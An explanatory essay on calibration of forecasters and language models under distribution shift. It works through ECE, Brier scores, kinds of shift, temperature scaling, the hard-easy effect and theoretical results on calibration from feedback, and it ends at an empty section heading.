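# Calibration under distribution shift: why confidence learned where feedback is plentiful can fail where it is scarce

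## Calibration, feedback and distribution shift explained

Calibration is how closely a person's or model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. When a calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80%, it rains on about eight such days in ten. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way a century ago, psychologists later applied the same check to human judgement, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to AI models. The check requires known outcomes, which are much easier to get for some questions than for others.

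A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can produce prose or computer code. Suppose a programmer asks one for a function, and it writes the function and gives a 90% chance that it works. Automatic tests show within seconds whether it does, and after a few thousand such requests the programmer can count how many of the functions given 90% passed. A research director then asks the same model whether a ten-year research strategy will succeed, and it again gives 90%. The outcome won't be known for a decade, and by then the director's successors will have revised the strategy several times and may well disagree about whether it succeeded. The model therefore has a track record for its estimates about code but not for its estimate about the strategy. Calibration under distribution shift is the problem of how far such a record applies to questions unlike the ones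 that produced it.

### A calibration check by hand

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with 60% confidence and ten with 90% confidence, and gets the following results.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots these rows, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence. Here the 60% group is on the diagonal and the 90% group is below it.

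The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| + (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.10

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A right answer at 60% costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36; at 90% a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. That gives

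Brier = (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 + 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.245

and the three confident mistakes account for about half of it.

Twenty answers are far too few to show that anyone is overconfident. A model with a true 90% chance of answering each of ten independent questions correctly would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) stresses that judging calibration requires a large and varied set of forecasts, not a single one. It illustrates the reliability diagram with a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

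ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If eight of the ten 60% answers had been right, both groups would be off by 20 points, in opposite directions. But if all twenty answers were in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and ECE would be zero.

### Why calibration is not enough

If the same twenty answers each had a confidence of 65%, the ECE would be zero, because thirteen of the twenty are right. Accuracy would be unchanged, and the confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Dawid (1982) made this point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* with a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, which is well calibrated but doesn't by itself make a forecaster good.

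Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance, and the original model scores hardly better, at about 0.55. A model can discriminate well even when its confidences are badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on their order.

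The Brier score registers both properties. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews the standard way of splitting it:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In this version, discrimination is the improvement in score that comes from separating the cases, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right overall. The original model's score is 0.0200 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, and the constant forecaster's is 0 − 0 + 0.2275 = 0.2275. The constant forecaster has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score because the model's overconfidence added eight times as much to its score as its slight discrimination subtracted.

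Calibration error alone can be badly misleading. Earlier researchers had used it to rank one method for correcting image classifiers' probabilities as the best. When Resin re-examined that method on a test with 100 image classes, it cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score.

The Brier score penalises this because it is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. (The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well.) The algebra is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

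p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of p = 0.7. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both have a worse expected score of 0.25. ECE doesn't reward honesty in this way. A forecaster can push it toward zero by quoting the overall accuracy on every question, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

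### Two sources of confidence in a language model

A weather forecaster gives one number. A language model offers at least two, and they can disagree.

The first comes from its output probabilities. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text, and researchers often take a geometric mean so that length alone does not make an answer look unlikely. This measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. For example, if a correct answer has five natural phrasings, its probability is split among them.

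The second source is the number a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Most users see only this one. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that on coding problems these numbers cluster at a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers.

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which of the two is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives one reason. Using five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang held every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its probability. The average token-based confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. That change alone reversed which source had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set.

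The difference in calibration between stated confidence and token probabilities can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on a multiple-choice test and found the two about equally calibrated in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore tells readers little unless they know which measure of confidence the evaluator used and how the evaluator obtained it.

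### Four properties of feedback

Feedback is information that shows whether an answer was right. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, distinguished kind learning environments, where people get accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth warned that people in wicked environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

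Feedback varies in four ways. Frequency is how often outcomes come back, and delay is how long they take. Clarity is how plainly an outcome shows whether the answer was right or wrong. Coverage is how much of the range of cases ever gets an outcome. Dense feedback is frequent, prompt, clear and broad in coverage, while sparse feedback lacks these qualities. The table shows roughly where six domains fall.

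| Domain | Frequency | Delay | Clarity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasts | Daily | About a day | High | Nearly every forecast |
| Computer-checked proofs | Every attempt | Usually short | Complete, for the formal statement | Only mathematics in formal language |
| Software tests | Every run | Seconds to hours | High, for the behaviour under test | Only what the tests exercise |
| Medical diagnosis | Some patients | Hours to years | Mixed | Patients with a follow-up or a confirming test |
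| Long-range policy | Rare | Years or decades | Low | Only the policies that governments adopt |
| Philosophy | Almost never | No fixed end | Low | Very little |

Rain forecasting is the classic kind case, and weather forecasters' good record is the usual evidence that dense feedback can produce good calibration. Formal proofs provide even clearer feedback. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, a chapter of an online book, explains that checking a fully written-out formal derivation is mechanical and always ends in a yes or a no. However, a proof can pass this check even if the mathematician has formalised the wrong theorem. Software tests have a similar weakness, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to try.

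Diagnosis is harder to classify, because an emergency physician sees many patients but may never learn what happened to those who went home. Even plentiful feedback can mislead. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues, and the pessimistic forecasts always came true, which seemed to confirm the method, but the physician's own hands were spreading the disease.

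Feedback on policy is similarly unclear. If a country's economy grows after a reform, nobody can observe how much it would have grown without the reform. In philosophy, people often also disagree about what would count as an answer.

Coverage is the easiest of the four properties to overlook. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires candidates who score above a cut-off on a test. The manager can compare the scores of those hired with their later performance, but never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, no matter how many years the hiring continues.

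Any of these placings can change. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives several cases where preparation makes checking easy. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is a lookup, and with good test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read the code line by line. Developers rely on such domains to train reasoning models because a program can mark each answer. As more mathematics is written in formal languages, more of it becomes checkable too. Better tools mostly improve clarity and coverage and reduce the effort of checking, but they do much less to shorten delay. The same essay gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate, as does a ten-year strategy.

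### Three kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the mix of questions and answers a system learned from, and the target distribution is the mix people use it on. Any difference between them is called distribution shift. An input from outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution.

Here x is the input (a question, an image, a patient's symptoms) and y is the right answer. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

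In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. What counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed, but the images are darker and have less contrast.

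In label shift, the base rates P(y) change while P(x | y), the way each kind of case looks, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August on X-rays from a population in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, then used in January during an outbreak. Suppose a certain shadow on the X-ray is fifty times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At a base rate of 0.1%, a patient with the shadow has about a 5% chance of pneumonia. If the outbreak raises the base rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 72%. A model that still gives 5% greatly underestimates the risk, even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

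In concept shift, the right answers to the same questions change, so P(y | x) changes while P(x) does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but that could be COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Real shifts rarely involve only one type. Moving from testing code to judging research strategies changes the questions, very probably the share of answers that are right, and arguably what "right" means. It also changes whether anyone ever learns the outcome, which none of the three definitions covers.

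"Unfamiliar" and "never checked" are therefore different properties. A question is unfamiliar if it differs from what the system learned from, and never checked if the system has never received feedback on its answers to such questions. A programming language may be new to a model, but running tests on the model's code still reveals its mistakes within hours. By contrast, the personnel manager sees low-scoring applications every week that look like all the others, but has never found out whether rejecting those applicants was a mistake.

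## Why a calibration score holds only for the distribution it was measured on

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer, and its questions come in two types. It is right on 95% of type A and 45% of type B. Whether the model is calibrated depends on the mix of the two types.

| Type A | Type B | Confidence | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
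| 50% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The model is the same in every row. If a is the share of type A questions, accuracy is 0.45 + 0.5a, which matches the model's confidence of 0.9 only when a is 0.9. The ECE is therefore zero only for that mix. Even then, the model is 5 points underconfident on type A and 45 points overconfident on type B, and these errors cancel because type A is nine times as common.

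Calibration by definition depends on the mix of questions, because the share of right answers is an average over the questions in the test. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, make this point about AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They write that calibration is "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge".

Suppose a second model gives the same answers but has 95% confidence on type A and 45% on type B. It is calibrated on every mix because its confidence is right for each type. This is why, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, covariate shift can look harmless: it doesn't change the probabilities that a classifier estimates. But on the original mix, both models have an ECE of zero, and only the Brier score distinguishes them (0.09 for the first and 0.0675 for the second).

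A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether calibration has failed. When the mix flips from 90/10 to 10/90, both models drop from 90% right to 50% right, but only the first loses its calibration. Afrin and Shihab prove the stronger result that two new domains can have the same accuracy gap from the original one, and the same spread of confidence scores, while the calibration error is zero in one and 50 points in the other. They also tested for a relationship in practice, using AI judges on eight kinds of task. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the failure of a transferred correction was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

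### When the base rate changes

Label shift is worse in one respect, because it can spoil the calibration of a model whose confidence was right for every input, as with the pneumonia predictor. Suppose a calibrated model screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. It gives 100 of the patients a 30% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. Those 30 are 15% of the sick patients, and the other 70 are 8.75% of the healthy ones.

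Then the base rate rises from 20% to 50%, while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Among 1,000 new patients, the 30% group now contains 75 of the 500 sick patients (15%) and about 44 of the 500 healthy ones (8.75%), so the chance of disease in the group is 75/119, or about 63%.

The shortcut is to work in odds. A probability p has odds p/(1 − p), and the correction multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Here that is 3/7 × (1 ÷ 1/4) = 12/7, which is again about 63%. With logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

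log-odds(new confidence) = log-odds(old confidence) + log-odds(new base rate) − log-odds(old base rate)

In the example, −0.85 + 0 − (−1.39) = 0.54. Every confidence moves by the same 1.39 on this scale, but the change in percentage points varies. A confidence of 5% becomes 17%, and one of 90% becomes 97%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives this adjustment from Bayes' rule for medical use. The adjustment requires that the old confidences be meaningful probabilities, that the user know both base rates, and that each class look the same as before, so that P(x | y) is unchanged. The last condition is most plausible when the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows why the correction is needed, using an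 example in which two classes are equally common at first and one then rises to 80%. Even the best possible classifier for the original data needs correcting after this change, and by the formula a 50% confidence in that class should become 80%.

The same formula harms calibration when the condition fails. The second model above is calibrated on both types, but its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the mix flips. A user who mistook this for label shift would lower its 95% confidences to 68% and its 45% confidences to 8%, giving a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.36. This mistake is easy to make with language models, where the label is whether the answer is right. A fall in the share of right answers looks like label shift, but it often means that people are asking harder questions, which is a change in the inputs.

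Concept shift has no comparable formula. *Shift Happens* describes it as hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between inputs and answers has changed in an unknown way.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

If nobody knows what kind of shift to expect, the obvious course is to measure the miscalibration and correct it directly. The most common method is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before the conversion:

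probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of questions with known answers. Dividing the model's scores by a positive number doesn't change which is highest, so its choices and accuracy stay the same.

With two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a temperature T. A temperature of 2 turns 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 75% (odds of 3 to 1). This correction is right if the model's 90% answers were correct 75% of the time on the questions used for fitting. On an easier mix, where they are correct 90% of the time, it makes the model underconfident by 15 points. On a harder mix, where they are correct only 60% of the time, it leaves the model overconfident by 15 points. For the first model in the worked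 example, no finite temperature would lower 90% to the 50% that the example's last mix requires.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four open language models trained to give answers people prefer, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and medicine. They derived the correction from similar questions in one condition and from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, in the other. The table gives the resulting ECE.

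| Model | No correction | Correction from Alpaca | Correction from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Jin and colleagues, who propose a rival method, conclude that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly, though their results are mixed. The Alpaca correction helped two models and hurt two. It did nearly as well as the matched correction on OLMo 2, but it turned a moderate error into a large one for Llama 3.1. A developer without answers to the new questions could not have known which case applied.

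Afrin and Shihab tested transfer on a larger scale, with 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between kinds of task, including school mathematics, code, summaries and trivia. Platt scaling, one of their corrections, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. (The label-shift correction is the special case where the multiplier is 1.) When fitted on the old task, it did harm in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%.

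This comparison changes the method as well as the data, so the 16 labels may not explain all of the advantage. Platt scaling adds a constant that can absorb the old task's base rate, while temperature scaling has no such constant. Each new task also had only 24 test questions, so the result of any single transfer is very noisy. Still, the worked examples would lead us to expect an advantage from even a little data from the right distribution.

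More elaborate corrections have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of a calibrator that learns from agreement between a model's answers, and good results on the original distribution did not predict which version would transfer. The version based on token probabilities had a low ECE on familiar data, but when it was moved between two sets of mathematics problems, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was supposed to improve. The other version, which has a learned first stage, transferred well. Under a change of language, its ECE was 0.08, against 0.14 for the raw probabilities.

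### Hidden miscalibration regimes

Real questions rarely come labeled by type, as they did in the worked example, and the groups on which a model is over- or underconfident may not match any subject heading. Multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, usually relies on someone specifying the groups. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a way to find such groups from a model's answers.

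The method estimates the following quantity for each question x:

δ(x) = probability of being right on x − confidence on x

A negative δ means overconfidence. In the worked example, δ is +0.05 on type A and −0.45 on type B. A single answer provides almost no information about δ, because an answer given with 70% confidence produces a difference of +0.3 if it is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. The method therefore averages these differences over similar questions.

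The difficult part is deciding which questions count as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to rearrange the language model's internal representations of the questions so that the local averages are as far from zero as possible, which separates overconfident regions from underconfident ones. They penalise small neighbourhoods because the network would otherwise isolate every question, and each average would then be a single answer that could be right or wrong by chance. They then mark the regions where the estimated δ is below −0.05 or above +0.05, and measure calibration there on questions that the network never trained on.

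They applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets. Three were multiple-choice tests, and the fourth asked which of two responses a person had preferred. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06 (on a smoothed version of ECE). On average, these regions contained 41% of the test examples. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, the excess was 0.13 and the region covered about a third of the examples.

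A search for bad regions will tend to find some by chance, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure with shuffled training labels on six combinations. For one Ministral model, the excess fell from 0.117 to zero. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.135 to 0.063, which suggests that nearly half of the effect could have come from the search. The real excess was larger than the shuffled one in all six cases, but the reported excess for some models is probably too high. Hidden regimes are also not universal. In the other 30 combinations, the excess was below 0.06, and for one Gemma model it was 0.02 or less on all four datasets.

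When a model is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, a correction that uses only the confidence score can't fix both, because it adjusts every 70% answer the same way. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the full test but often worsened it on questions where the model had been well calibrated. A local correction based on δ reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, but it needs marked answers from every region it corrects. The method can show that a good overall score depends on the mix of questions in the test, but it has no data on kinds of questions the test left out.

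### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 language models, using six sets of questions. Across all models and question sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

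That average combines very different results. GPT-4o had 86% confidence on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test but got only 36% of them right. On reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, it had 79% confidence and got 93% right. If an evaluator mixed the two sets, with about one puzzle for every four reading questions, GPT-4o's average confidence would match its accuracy almost exactly.

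Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which little besides difficulty varies. The model must guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier. The actual probability for each guess comes from official US life tables.

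With a 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the chance of being right rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical: confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it stays closer to the middle.

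The effect varied greatly between models. Among six ordinary chat models, overconfidence rose by about 7 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty. Difficulty here is how far the best possible guess fell short of certainty. Among five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, overconfidence rose by less than 2 points. Memory may explain some of this difference, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recalling the life tables in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no such signs, and they also showed a much weaker effect than most of the chat models. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and these results give some reason to expect a smaller effect in newer reasoning models.

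A model calibrated on a moderately hard test tends to be overconfident on a harder one, even if the subject and format stay the same.

### Does sorting by difficulty create the pattern?

Many studies of the hard-easy effect face a serious objection. Researchers often classify questions as hard by how many people got them wrong. Dorst (2021), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that this sorting would produce the effect even in a perfectly rational forecaster.

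Dorst imagines a forecaster who predicts the tosses of biased coins, whose chances of landing heads range from 50% to 100%. The forecaster can see each coin's bias and always predicts heads with confidence equal to it, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all the tosses. Dorst simulated many such tests and sorted them by the share of correct predictions. On tests where 90% of predictions were correct, average confidence was 77%. On tests where 60% were correct, it was 72.7%. The forecaster looks underconfident on the "easy" tests and overconfident on the "hard" ones.

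A test usually has few correct predictions for two reasons. Its coins were less biased than usual, which the forecaster could see and allow for, and more of them landed tails than expected, which nobody could have foreseen. Sorting tests by their results therefore selects for bad luck. In the extreme case, a researcher who examined only the wrong answers would find everyone overconfident.

This is correct, but it doesn't explain the LifeEval results. Michael and colleagues set the margin before the model answered, and the model could see it. They also scored each guess by its probability in the life tables, not by when particular people died, so luck didn't affect the score. A forecaster who knew the tables would have given about 10% on the hardest questions, where the models gave 34%.

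The objection applies more strongly to the comparison between logic puzzles and reading questions, because the researchers judged difficulty there from the scores. But luck averages out as the number of questions grows. With 86 logic puzzles, chance would typically move a model's score by about 5 points, far too little to explain why GPT-4o's confidence was 50 points too high.

Luck also doesn't fully explain the results of Dorst's own experiment, which asked roughly 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people. On the harder questions, participants were 75% confident but only 45% right. Dorst simulated 8 million tests with a forecaster whose confidence was roughly rational but noisy, and only 183 of those tests had a share of correct answers as low as 51.5%. To match the data more closely, Dorst had to assume that a person's evidence can mislead on a whole subject at once,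 so that someone who is wrong about one city is more likely to be wrong about others. This assumption is plausible, but Dorst added it after seeing the results and advises caution about the comparison.

The sorting must therefore use information that was available before the answer. A forecaster can allow for a narrow margin or an unfamiliar subject, but not for chance. Hidden miscalibration regimes meet this condition because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define them by the content of the questions and check them on fresh answers. A shift to harder questions also meets it, provided that something in the questions shows they are harder.

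Dorst mainly argues against inferring irrationality from miscalibration, and that part of the argument still holds. In one example, a teacher unknowingly gives a student called Georgie an outdated geography textbook. Georgie reasons well from the book but is confidently wrong about much of geography. Someone who relied on Georgie's answers would still be misled. To correct them, Georgie would have to find out which were wrong, since more careful reasoning from the same book wouldn't help.

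## How feedback on outcomes makes a forecaster calibrated

Georgie needed feedback to find out which answers were wrong. Statisticians have worked out what feedback can guarantee in a simple setting, where a forecaster states the chance of rain each evening and learns the next day whether it rained.

### What a Bayesian forecaster expects

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of the weather and updates them after each day's outcome. The forecaster is coherent if these probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets it considers fair can guarantee it a loss. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian who gets feedback must be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

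Let qᵢ be the forecast for day i, made with everything known the day before, and let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Choose any endless series of days, such as all those with a forecast close to 30%. If Π is the forecaster's own probability, the theorem is

Π(the average of Yᵢ − qᵢ over the first n chosen days → 0 as n → ∞) = 1

The days can be chosen by any rule that uses only information available before each day. Someone who chose days by their outcomes could pick only the dry ones, and the frequency of rain would then be zero whatever the forecasts were. A physician who hears only about the patients who came back sicker gets feedback selected by outcome.

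The theorem holds because qᵢ is the forecaster's expected value of Yᵢ given the past. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the next error therefore has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the errors are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Dawid's full proof uses martingale theory to show that the average also converges to zero with probability one. Feedback matters because the forecaster has seen the earlier errors and taken them into account.

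Because of this certainty, a coherent forecaster has to discount any evidence of miscalibration, however strong. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that over many days 80% of the maximums exceed the temperature named. The forecaster must regard this as an extraordinary run of luck. By their own probabilities, each day was an independent fair coin toss, and tomorrow's forecast already takes into account everything they could learn from the record.

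Bayesians learn from outcomes, but only what their starting assumptions allow. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, with all values equally likely at first. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so 80 rainy days out of 100 lead to a forecast of 79%. If rainy and dry days alternate, the forecasts settle near 50%, which is calibrated overall. But the forecaster will never notice that a dry day always follows a rainy one, because they assumed that the chance of rain is the same every day.

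Dawid found it troubling that a rational person should give zero probability to something as ordinary as being miscalibrated. He concluded that a forecaster with a long bad record should recalibrate, even though this would make the forecaster incoherent. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane added that no finite record can settle what happens in the limit, and that no human could specify in advance how to respond to every possible future observation, which the theorem assumes a forecaster can do. Kadane's first point implies that the theorem describes only what the forecaster believes and doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the weather.

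### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid asked whether any set of starting probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could. In the proof, the real chance of rain depends on the forecast in a way that ensures the two never agree. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

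In the simplest version, an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast from the past. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the ECE is at least 0.5 even though the forecaster sees every outcome. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because a Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences that cause such failures.

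Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that such sequences are the normal case in one mathematical sense. Suppose two players take turns writing the weather, each adding as many days as they like, and the second player wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated. At each turn, the second player makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error on either the low forecasts or the high ones reaches 25 points. The first player can then write any weather, but the second player can always push the error back up at the next turn, so the error never settles at zero. Topologists call a set of sequences typical if the second player can always force the result into it. Belot also shows that the same typical sequence can make every forecasting rule that a computer could carry out miscalibrated.

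Failure can be typical in this sense without being likely. If a fair coin decided the weather, a constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated with probability one, so the sequences that defeat it would have a total probability of zero. Belot criticizes the idea that rationality requires a Bayesian to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical, but sees no special problem for practising statisticians.

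### How randomising restores the guarantee

The opponent can prevent calibration because it knows the forecast before choosing the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster pick the forecast partly at random, for example by drawing lots between 30% and 40%. The opponent may know the method and the whole past but must choose the weather without seeing the draw. They proved that the forecaster can then get as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of weather.

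Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, *Calibration*, gives a short argument for why this is possible. If the opponent had to announce the chance of rain each day, the forecaster could repeat it, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that when two players have opposite interests, finitely many strategies and the freedom to randomise, neither gains by hearing the other's strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

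That argument doesn't produce the strategy, but *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives one simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the permitted forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

1. For each permitted forecast, calculate its past error, which is the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast, minus the forecast itself. An untried forecast has an error of zero.
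2. If any forecast has an error of zero, use it, starting with the untried ones.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive error and the higher a negative one. Draw between them, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other's error.

Step 3 always works because the error can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so it must change sign somewhere in between. Suppose it changes sign between 30% and 40%.

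| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days | Share rainy | Error | Probability of use today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | +0.10 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 20 | 7 | 35% | −0.05 | 2/3 |

If it rains today, a draw of 30% makes a bad record worse, while a draw of 40% improves one. To see how these effects balance, multiply the past error of the drawn forecast by today's error. A positive product means that today's error adds to the old one, and a negative product means that it offsets it. The expected product is

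- with rain: 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.7 + 2/3 × (−0.05) × 0.6 = 0.0033
- without rain: 1/3 × 0.10 × (−0.3) + 2/3 × (−0.05) × (−0.4) = 0.0033

The weather makes no difference to the result, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The small remaining error comes from the distance between 30% and 40%, and it shrinks on a finer grid. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error eventually falls to at most half a grid step, or 5 percentage points here.

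The method uses no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name for it than forecasting, because it only repairs the past record. An opponent who saw the drawn number before choosing the outcome could defeat it. A fixed rule can succeed even against such an opponent if the score treats neighbouring forecasts as nearly the same, so that 49% and 50% no longer have entirely separate records.

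The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For the classical method, the total calibration error after T days grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a constant factor, so the average error shrinks like T^(−1/3). Reducing the bound on the average to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many outcomes. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent to about 0.663, which reduces the 1,000 to about 930. If neighbouring forecasts share their records, the total grows like √T, and a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many outcomes. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can guarantee a better rate. These rates are for the worst possible weather, and a forecaster may do much better in ordinary weather.

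### Why calibration does not prove expertise

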